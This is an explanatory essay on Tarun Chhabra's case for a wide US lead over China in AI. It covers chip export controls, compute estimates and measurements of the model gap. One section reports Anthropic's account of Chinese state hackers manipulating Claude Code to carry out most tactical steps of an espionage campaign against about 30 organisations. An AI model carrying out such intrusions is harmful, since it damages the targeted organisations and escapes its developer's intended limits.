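# Tarun Chhabra on US–China AI competition and the compute advantage

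## Who Chhabra is and what he argues

Tarun Chhabra is an American national security specialist who heads national security policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He argues that the United States and its democratic allies must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence by as wide a margin as possible. His argument depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. He says China has the engineers, electricity and money but too few advanced chips, and that export controls (government rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it) can keep it short of them for some years.

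### Career and texts

Chhabra trained as a lawyer and is a former speechwriter to the secretary of defense. At the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he directed a project on international order and, according to Brookings' profile *Tarun Chhabra*, co-led an initiative on China's growing global influence. He was also a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

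From 2021 to 2025 he was President Biden's coordinator for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, the job covered AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum information science. He led the development of US policy on export controls and on investment into and out of the country, and ran the diplomacy on these matters with Japan, South Korea, India, the European Union and others. So when he defends the chip controls, he is partly defending his own work. Besides working at Anthropic, he is a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

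Most of his argument appears in three texts. The earliest is a 2019 paper for Brookings, which he wrote as a scholar before he had the government post or the company job. The second is *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview of 4 September 2025 with Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology. The third and fullest is *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his written statement to a Senate foreign relations subcommittee for a hearing on 2 December 2025.

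In the two later texts, Chhabra speaks partly for himself and partly for his employer, and his pronouns usually show which. He uses "I" when he gives the Senate his policy recommendations. He uses "we" when he says that the Biden administration acted too slowly to protect America's lead, although he had been the official in charge. When asked about this in the interview, he readily agreed that the government could have done more, and faster. He also used "we" for the forecast behind his urgency, telling ChinaTalk that Anthropic expected transformative AI to arrive within about three years.

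Chhabra does not speak for a government in either text. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, set out the Biden administration's position when he said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. Chhabra defended that position in the interview and used almost the same words to the Senate. Anthropic has set out its position separately, in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which backs export controls on chips, and through its co-founder Jack Clark. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) told a House committee that winning the race is necessary but not sufficient, because developers also have to get safety right. Chhabra says less about safety. In his Senate statement, he addresses it mainly by proposing voluntary standards on trusted AI and by complaining that leading Chinese laboratories publish little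 about how they test their models.

### Anthropic's stake in the question

Anthropic stands to gain if Washington takes Chhabra's advice, because its Chinese competitors will compete less well if they cannot get chips. He also accuses them of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities, which harms American developers such as Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in China or another restricted region. Chhabra then asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting such access across the AI sector, which would hold Anthropic's American rivals to a limit similar to its own.

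Government sales are another interest. Chhabra wants the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) much faster, and in the interview he mentioned Anthropic's Defense Department contract. Soon afterwards, on 27 February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after a reported dispute over certain uses of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

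This interest justifies checking the argument but not dismissing it. Outsiders can check most of Chhabra's claims, such as how many AI chips China makes and which machines its factories lack. He worked on the controls before he joined Anthropic. David Feith made much the same case for compute in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the Senate banking committee. Feith is a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council and now works at the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

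The other side of the debate also has a financial interest. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, lobbied for months before Washington eased its rules on sales to China, according to a Reuters story on Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chhabra's arguments warrant more caution where they rely on Anthropic's own statements, especially its forecast of how soon AI will become transformative.

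### Chips, machines and the firms that control them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Each calculation is simple, but there are so many that developers spread them over AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of calculations at once, and gather the chips in data centres by the hundred thousand. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every additional user adds to the compute it needs. A developer short of chips has to choose between training a better model and serving more people with its current one. A shortage also hurts research because, as CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) points out, developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better training methods.

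Designing a chip and making it are separate businesses. Nvidia designs the H200 and the newer, more powerful Blackwell series. The factories that make such chips are mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC is the leading manufacturer. A factory builds a chip in layers by repeatedly printing a pattern with light, etching it, depositing new material and inspecting the result. Each step has its own machines. "Chipmaking equipment" means these machines, their components and the servicing that keeps them running.

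Printing is the hardest step to copy. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography prints the finest patterns with light of very short wavelength, and only one firm in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. A factory without them can get some way with older models by exposing the same layer several times, but the extra passes take time and spoil more chips. Chhabra accordingly says that China is struggling to produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better at scale. (The number is a label for a generation of chips, and a smaller one means denser circuits.)

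Few firms can do any of this, because each step took decades of engineering to master, a factory costs billions, and a machine that only a handful of factories will buy cannot support many makers. At several points in the supply chain, one country or company is therefore very hard to replace. American firms design the leading AI chips and make much of the equipment. Taiwan has the factories, the Netherlands has ASML, and Japanese firms supply other essential machines and materials. CNAS concludes that governments can control compute much more easily than algorithms or know-how, because compute is physical and its supply chain is narrow.

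The United States does not control this supply chain alone, though. Anthropic puts the American share of world semiconductor production at 12%, down from 40% in 1990, and says that factories outside the United States make 90% of the most advanced chips. American rules on chipmaking therefore work only to the extent that allied governments cooperate or American law applies to their companies.

As Feith puts it, finished chips give China compute today, while chipmaking equipment lets it make advanced chips tomorrow.

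### US export rules from 2018 to December 2026

The first Trump administration started with individual companies, taking action in 2018 and 2019 against ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that from then on, Beijing had every reason to see dependence on American technology as a bad bet. In 2019 Washington also began working with the Netherlands to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China.

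In October 2022 the Biden administration, with Chhabra coordinating its technology policy, went much further and restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a package to close loopholes. The chip rules took effect on 17 November 2023, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. CNAS dates further tightening to 2024 and 2025.

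On 15 January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers: close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on the compute they could buy, and adversaries faced strict controls. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recounts in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that companies had until 15 May to comply, but that on 13 May the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

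The withdrawal seems to have opened a loophole. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales to Chinese firms both in China and abroad, and the Biden administration had included that restriction in the Diffusion Rule. Feith explains that, with the rule's status uncertain, Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers with Blackwell chips that their parent companies could not. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that the licence requirement for firms headquartered in China predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied, wherever the firm was located.

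In April 2025 the second Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it allowed them in July. On 2 December Chhabra urged senators to block sales of H200-class chips to China as well as Blackwells. President Trump approved H200 sales later that month.

BIS set out the terms on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and equivalent chips with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

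In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Feith had suggested in June that resistance in Beijing might explain this as much as American discipline did. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and said there were no current plans for more, according to Ya Libnan.

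As of early December 2026, BIS presumes denial for Blackwell-class chips and considers H200-class chips case by case, though Nvidia is shipping none. On 19 November, BIS published a rule covering remote access, the renting of chips that stay in another country, to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The same document formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them.

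Policy has moved toward Chhabra's position on remote access, on which he had asked for action a year earlier, but against his position on the H200. More changes may come. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day BIS published the rule, and their dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

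### The case in four premises

Chhabra divides the competition with China into three contests. The first is over the frontier. The second is over what he calls global diffusion, the spread of a country's AI models, chips and services through the world market (this is separate from the Diffusion Rule). The third is over adoption, the use of AI by a country's firms, armed forces and intelligence agencies. He warns that the United States could lead at the frontier and still lose in the long run by adopting AI too slowly. Compute matters in all three contests, so he returns to chips whichever one he is discussing.

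Chhabra's argument needs four steps, which he does not number, and they depend on one another. For instance, a long chip shortage in China would help the United States little if the important advances came after the shortage ended.

1. **Who leads in AI matters greatly.** Chhabra ties the lead to military and intelligence power, and to whether AI spreads democratic or authoritarian values.
2. **Compute is China's binding shortage.** Of the three resources he lists for frontier AI (energy, talent and compute), it is the only one in which he thinks China meaningfully lags.
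3. **Export controls prolong that shortage.** He sees next to no chance of stopping China's indigenisation, the replacement of foreign technology with its own, and asks what the United States can do in the meantime.
4. **The years gained are likely to be the decisive ones.** He treats this as a matter of odds. If transformative AI within about three years of September 2025 was even somewhat more likely than not, he argued, the United States should not let the race become close.

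## Why he says democracies must lead: surveillance and military power

Chhabra gives a political and a military reason why it matters who leads in AI. He says the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to make its hold on China permanent and to help other governments control their citizens. He also expects anything useful that Chinese AI companies build to reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. The two arguments rest on different evidence, and a wide American lead would reduce some of these dangers more than others.

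### Surveillance and the survival of dictatorships

Chhabra made the political argument first, in his 2019 Brookings paper, *The China challenge, democracy, and U.S. grand strategy*, which is about defending democracy and hardly mentions chips. He argued that China might threaten democracy more than the Soviet Union had, partly because digital surveillance could give the Chinese Communist Party more control than earlier dictatorships ever achieved.

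He started from a 2005 argument by the political scientists George Downs and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita that autocracies were growing richer without becoming freer because their rulers had learned to avoid the political consequences of growth. One way is to deny people what they need to organise an opposition, such as a free internet and open academic research. Chhabra thought AI would give rulers a further advantage. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent each had 500 to 900 million monthly active users in its sector, and the Chinese state claimed unrestricted access to their data. The party could combine that data with its own surveillance, which most liberal democracies forbid, and use AI to predict and steer people's behaviour.

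A government that can spot opposition before it forms has little reason to reform. Chhabra warned that paths to liberalisation "may be choked off for good". In *The Challenge of China*, a Center on National Security interview from October 2019, he said new technologies would allow "something like the perfection of dictatorship".

Chhabra's main evidence from inside China was Xinjiang, where the party had interned up to a million Uighur Muslims and was trying to control many more through physical and digital surveillance. This is good evidence that the party will use such tools against a whole population, but weaker evidence that AI can make a dictatorship permanent, because the party also relied on mass internment, which needs no AI. He described Xinjiang as an experiment and acknowledged that the technology might take time to mature.

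He gave more examples of exports. Vietnam and Thailand had copied China's approach to filtering the internet. Chinese suppliers had reportedly provided surveillance or censorship equipment to Ethiopia, Iran, Malaysia, Russia, Venezuela, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that Chinese companies were using AI and facial recognition in almost 20 countries to build systems for identifying threats to "public order". *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a report that Chhabra wrote with four others for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited an estimate of more than 100 countries, but that figure also includes countries that buy from Russia or only imitate the methods.

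Scholars disagreed about whether Beijing wanted to spread its system or was only protecting itself. Chhabra thought this was largely beside the point, since policymakers have to deal with the cumulative effect of China's example and its sales. That is sensible for a planner, but it makes his argument depend on what buyers do with the surveillance equipment. Research from his own Brookings project complicated that argument. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) found that countries strategically important to Beijing were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, but so were countries with high crime rates. *Global China*, an overview of the project by Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues (2020), reported her finding that adoption correlated relatively little with how democratic a country was. Democracies that want to fight crime are evidently among the buyers.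 The equipment may still weaken them, as Chhabra feared, but sales figures alone don't show whether it does.

By December 2025 Chhabra had shifted his emphasis to social engineering, telling the Senate that AI could "turbocharge" it "at scale". He said that if the Chinese Communist Party won the race, its "engineers of the soul" would shape how the world develops and uses AI, whereas the United States, if it won, could build transparency, accountability, individual rights and due process into the technology. "Engineers of the soul" was Stalin's phrase for writers, whom he saw as instruments of state power. Chhabra took it from a 2017 talk by John Garnaut, a former Australian government adviser, who traced the party's ideology from Lenin through Stalin and Mao to Xi Jinping.

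In 2019 he had worried mostly about what governments do with data on their own people, but he had since become more worried about whose AI everyone else uses. For example, he had agreed with ChinaTalk's host that Chinese-run AI companions were a concern because they extend China's ability to manipulate information. An American lead could plausibly help with that if foreign customers choose the better models. It would help much less in Xinjiang, where the party built its surveillance with technology it already had, so a chip shortage could at most limit what it adds.

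### From commercial AI to the Chinese military

On ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked Chhabra for his best unclassified case that American chips and chipmaking tools help arm the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Chhabra began by saying that Chinese companies stopped resisting the security services when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Since then, he said, it has been safe to assume that the PLA and the intelligence services will get any commercial technology they can use.

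In his Senate statement, Chhabra said that Chinese national security laws can compel companies to share data and to work with the PLA and the intelligence services. He also pointed to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of channelling commercial technology into military and intelligence use. China's big cloud companies already provide cloud and cybersecurity services to national security agencies, and he saw no reason why they would not provide AI as well.

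This is mostly an inference from how the Chinese system works, although Chhabra did mention a *Wall Street Journal* article on the PLA's use of commercial AI. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the inference, arguing that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no link to the military, and that American officials largely misunderstand military-civil fusion. But that claim is about what the companies do now, while Chhabra is concerned with what the state can make them do. If he is right about the law, a company that has no military customers still could not refuse one.

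It is harder to say how much the PLA would gain. Chhabra and colleagues summarised work by Elsa Kania, who found that China still faced significant hurdles in testing AI-enabled weapons, training people to use them and making them work in real conditions. Chhabra also thinks that better models alone would not be enough for the United States. By his figures, China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large, so China might be better placed to turn powerful AI into military strength. He also doubts that the United States can deter an adversary that expects US munitions to run out within weeks.

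Chhabra is most concrete about cyber operations. He told ChinaTalk that an Anthropic demonstration suggested that repeating the breach of the credit agency Equifax would probably cost well under 50 cents in model use.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Chhabra's main example for senators was a cyber espionage campaign that his own company, Anthropic, detected and disrupted in September 2025. Anthropic considers it the first documented case of cyber espionage orchestrated by AI, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, manufacturers and government agencies. Chhabra said that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations on its own, while people intervened only at strategic decision points. Those percentages are Anthropic's,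 and he did not say how many break-ins succeeded.

The attackers were using an American model. They had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

The case supports part of the premise, since it is evidence that Chinese state hackers will use capable AI against foreign targets when they can get it. But it complicates another part, because the United States was ahead in AI at the time and its lead did not prevent the attacks. A wider lead alone would have given the attackers a better tool. Restricting who can use American models and improving cyber defence would address the problem more directly. Chhabra asked for such restrictions and said that Anthropic was working on cyber defence.

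The attack can also be read in his favour. Anthropic was able to notice the abuse and act because it could monitor its own service, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running an equally good Chinese model on chips in China. On this reading, the lead is valuable because it pushes attackers towards systems that American companies can monitor. That benefit disappears once models outside those companies' control are good enough for the job, which may happen well before they match the best American models.

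### Why as large a lead as possible

Even if Chhabra is right about surveillance and the PLA, it does not follow that the United States should lead by as much as it can. A modest lead might be enough, or pursuing a large one might do more harm than good.

His argument for a large lead draws on the Cold War. Some people in Washington favoured an "n minus 2" policy, which would keep rivals two generations of technology behind. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that this idea became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great enemy preparing to fight it. CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, had not followed this policy. Chhabra believes China is planning military operations against the United States, so he thinks Washington has to reconsider.

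Schneider objected that perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the chips go directly to uses such as nuclear modelling, and that the vast majority do commercial work. Chhabra accepted that controls would have some "collateral impact". He said that how much to accept depends on the advantage one expects from the technology, and that the government should take more risk if AI could be transformative. His argument here therefore depends at least as much on his forecast for AI as on his view of the Chinese government.

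His own record partly supports this. In 2019 he already took a dark view of the party, but he mainly recommended investment in research, education, infrastructure, alliances and defence. He told the Center on National Security that Americans benefited from the use of Google's Android and its machine-learning software TensorFlow in China, and that Washington should not necessarily restrict such exports. Chips were an early exception. By February 2020 Imbrie and colleagues, including Chhabra, were recommending export controls that would keep China dependent on imported AI chips.

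### The danger of racing

Critics reply that trying to win makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner. According to the Cairo Review essay, if leaders believe that the first country to build human-level AI will gain a decisive advantage, the one that thinks it is behind has a reason to attack the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, the source of American developers' chips. Meanwhile, the rivalry blocks agreement on safety rules, which cannot work globally without China. The essay cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

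In 2019, Chhabra considered the risk of provoking Beijing, writing that planners have to steer between underreaction and overreaction, both of which carry risks. He cited strong evidence that Beijing's foreign policy had so far responded to perceived opportunities and not to American provocation. He told the Center on National Security that he would rather see a "controlled reaction" early than wait for Beijing to misjudge American resolve, when the reaction might be far worse. His argument addresses a worry about diplomacy and war, but not the problem of developers who skip safety tests because they are afraid of falling behind.

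Imbrie and colleagues warned that countries might rush to deploy untested or unsafe AI. They suggested that American, Chinese and European experts work together to define standards for robust systems, and also proposed small joint projects and unofficial dialogues on safety. They surveyed 15 officials from 11 allied and partner countries and the European Union, who rated America's commitment to responsible AI at 7.3 out of 10 and China's at 3.8, which fits Chhabra's case. But some of the officials said the American desire to "win" against China was an obstacle to working with the United States.

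Chhabra does not propose talking to China about AI safety in either of his two main texts from 2025. The voluntary standards he recommended to the Senate are for like-minded allies and partners. The closest he comes to an answer is saying that the race should not be close. This may imply that a country far ahead has room to be careful, but he does not make that argument. Amodei has said more. The Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called for both continued restrictions on chip sales to China and a global slowdown in AI development, and said the slowdown would require China's cooperation.

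### Abuse by American governments and companies

Chhabra told senators that the choice is between democracies with the rule of law and authoritarian states. In 2019, however, he was blunt about the American record. He wrote that technology companies had gained unprecedented knowledge of their users and power over them. He recalled American interference in democratic elections abroad during the Cold War, and noted that Freedom House ranked the United States behind 51 of the 86 countries it considered free. He wanted Americans to repair their own democracy and to create institutions that would keep AI consistent with liberal values. In his two later texts, he proposes no new limits on what the armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with AI.

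Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026 tested this argument. According to Boguslaw (2026), in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, the company had refused to let the military use its tools for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute suggests that an American government, too, may resist limits on surveillance, but it also gives some support to Chhabra's distinction between political systems. Anthropic faced a presidential order against federal use of its technology and was still able to sell shares to the public in November. By Chhabra's account of what happened after Jack Ma's disappearance, a Chinese company could not have done the same.

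But the safeguard was one company's decision, and Boguslaw reports that Anthropic has since been hiring people to restart military contracts. He also reports, from job postings and interviews with its security officials, that the company is building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development and to predict incidents. Anthropic did not respond to his magazine's request for comment. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) adds that one of the four trustees who elect most of the company's board is Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, whose research on compute supports Chhabra's case. Such ties make Anthropic a less independent check on the security agencies, though they do not prove abuse.

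### Chinese charges of monopoly

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper favouring an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, which accuses the company of using political power to weaken its competitors and win markets abroad. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but Anthropic does have that commercial interest. When Amodei renewed the call for chip restrictions in September, China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Associated Press reports.

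Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, made a more personal attack that month in a blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) recounts his fear that a few companies will keep the best AI and leave everyone else with feeble versions. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply frontier AI openly and cheaply, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but found Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive of the post. Liu also wrote that he keeps working on models that will replace his own skills because other companies would build them anyway. Commercial competition alone may therefore keep Chinese researchers racing even if Washington stops.

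Chhabra answers the charge of hostility by saying that the contest is between systems of government, not peoples. He has held this view for years. In 2019 he warned against repeating the Chinese Exclusion Act and the McCarthyist purges, and said that Washington should protect Chinese Americans from pressure by Beijing. In his Senate statement, he said that well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers who cannot get the best AI are victims of the Chinese Communist Party. The restrictions cannot reflect this distinction, because they apply to companies based on where they or their owners are headquartered, regardless of what the people in them believe.

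The reply also does not address Liu's complaint, which is about private companies. Chhabra shared part of that worry in 2019, when he wrote of the "concentrated, private power" of technology companies. In 2025 he wanted several AI suppliers to compete for the armed forces' business, but he did not say what should limit those few companies' power over everyone else.

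## Why he treats compute as China's main constraint

Chhabra wants a wide American lead in AI. He focuses on chips because all three of the races he describes, to the frontier, for global diffusion and for adoption, require compute, and he thinks compute is the one major input China is short of.

### What each race needs

Frontier AI developers use their compute for training and experiments. Chhabra told senators that advanced AI systems rely on hundreds of thousands of chips and will soon rely on millions.

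Global diffusion of AI depends on inference capacity, because every new customer abroad adds to the load. In the summer of 2026, Chhabra said on a Stanford podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, that the Chinese companies Z.AI and Moonshot AI were already having trouble meeting demand for their new models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He does not want them to solve that problem with American chips. He cites 5G as a precedent. By his account, foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's supply chain until subsidised Chinese companies were strong enough to crowd them out.

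Adoption also requires compute, because a bank or an intelligence agency needs more of it the more it uses AI in its daily work. China may be able to adopt AI with less compute, though. Around the end of 2024, in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said he thought Beijing favoured robotics and industrial AI over consumer products in the hope that scarce compute would go further. He doubted that this would work, because developers learn much of what they know from consumers and businesses.

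### Electricity, talent and chips

China is well ahead on electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. His Chinese number came from the research group Climate Energy Finance and his American one from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. He also said that China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while regional American grids typically keep 15 percent more. On the podcast he put the ratio of new supply at 7 or 8 to 1. These figures somewhat overstate China's lead because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which reach full output only part of the time, but China would still be ahead after correcting for that.

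For a data centre, getting electricity quickly matters more than its price. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost its owner more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Spare power also lets China use worse chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more energy. China has enough power to run them, but it would still have to obtain that many chips.

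On talent, Chhabra says China produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States and trains most of its researchers at home, so disruptions to international migration would hurt it less. His source, a 2021 study of doctorates, covers scientists and engineers in general and does not count AI researchers. Few people dispute the conclusion. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, said on the same podcast that China has very talented AI researchers.

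Chhabra also told ChinaTalk that China has the capital. But his employer Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), which called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, says that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they need. Miller had noticed that AI chips were reportedly cheaper to rent in China than in America, and that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google and Microsoft had. Companies that lacked only chips would probably have behaved differently. Those observations are two years old, and a chip shortage itself reduces revenue, but money may well be a second constraint that Chhabra leaves out.

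He told the Senate that the best American chip designs are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies' chips are produced in far greater numbers, "likely by two orders of magnitude". He cited testimony from June 2025 by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, so both figures come from officials responsible for the controls. His other evidence is mixed. China imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, but that total includes ordinary chips for cars and phones. Xi Jinping's admission to the Politburo in April 2025 that China lacked "key core technologies" is stronger evidence, as are the complaints about compute from the heads of Chinese AI companies. But those companies want to buy American chips, so they have a reason to stress how much they need them.

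### Why 400 to 1 becomes 6 to 1

Chhabra does not multiply his two numbers, but a reader might. Chips that are four times as capable, made in a hundred times the quantity, give the American side 400 times as much new compute each year. Yet RAND estimated in 2025 that the United States had 77 percent of the world's AI compute and China 12 percent, which is about 6 to 1. (RAND's text also speaks of "roughly 10 times", which its own percentages do not support.)

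The two figures differ partly because the 400-to-1 ratio covers one year's production, while RAND counted every chip in use, including those from years when the gap was smaller. The bigger reason is that the ratio is based on whose industry designed and made the chips, while RAND's shares are based on which country has them. If China had relied on its own factories at 400 to 1, it would have had 0.25 percent as much compute as the United States. It had about 16 percent as much, so most of its compute must have come from elsewhere.

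RAND explains how China got its AI chips. Nvidia legally sold it chips such as the H800 and H20, which were modified to comply with export rules. Smugglers brought in more, typically tens of thousands. The largest leak was at TSMC, which made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND estimated that these were equivalent to roughly a million Nvidia H100s.

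Newer estimates suggest that 400 to 1 is too high even for production. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, or ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1 in Nvidia's favor. Google and Amazon chips widen the American lead, but the other American designers would have to make fifteen times as much compute as Nvidia for the ratio to reach 400 to 1 in 2026. For installed compute, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share at around 75 percent in 2025, close to RAND's figure. Anthropic also cites a study in which tighter US restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

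By any of these estimates, Chhabra is right that China cannot make nearly enough AI chips. But a Chinese developer's handicap today depends on the chips it can get, so the 6 to 1 ratio is the better guide. That ratio may overstate the handicap, because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the foreign supply stopped, the ratio would move towards the much more lopsided production ratio as older chips became obsolete.

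### How far behind Chinese models are

One objection is that Chinese models stay close to American ones despite their shortage of compute. This objection looked strongest on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote *Agile Alliances* with Chhabra and others in 2020, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

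On the podcast, Chhabra said American developers were still six to nine months ahead. Baker's best guess was about six months. Both work for companies that stand to gain from these estimates, so outside measurements deserve more weight.

The most careful of these treat models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. Fitting this to thousands of results puts all the models on one scale, and the gap is the time since an American model first scored as high as the best Chinese one does now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro this way, and the research group Epoch AI uses a similar method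 for its index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), places Kimi K3 both on Epoch's index and on a simpler weighted average of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Measurement | Chinese models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
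| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 (6.1 on trend) |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 (2.9 on trend) |

The choice of tests accounts for much of the spread. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 was only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish. CAISI, which had committed in advance to its own set of benchmarks, including tests that developers could not have seen, put the gap at eight months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber capabilities, which worry Chhabra most.

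Some widely quoted figures for the gap are percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index in April, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These percentages do not convert into months. When the top models all score near the maximum, the last few points can take a long time to gain.

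Still, the gap probably did narrow. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Chhabra's range fits the measurements up to spring 2026, but by July its low end, or Baker's figure of six months, fitted better. Chhabra described Anthropic's view as "pretty consistent", but in July the company was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

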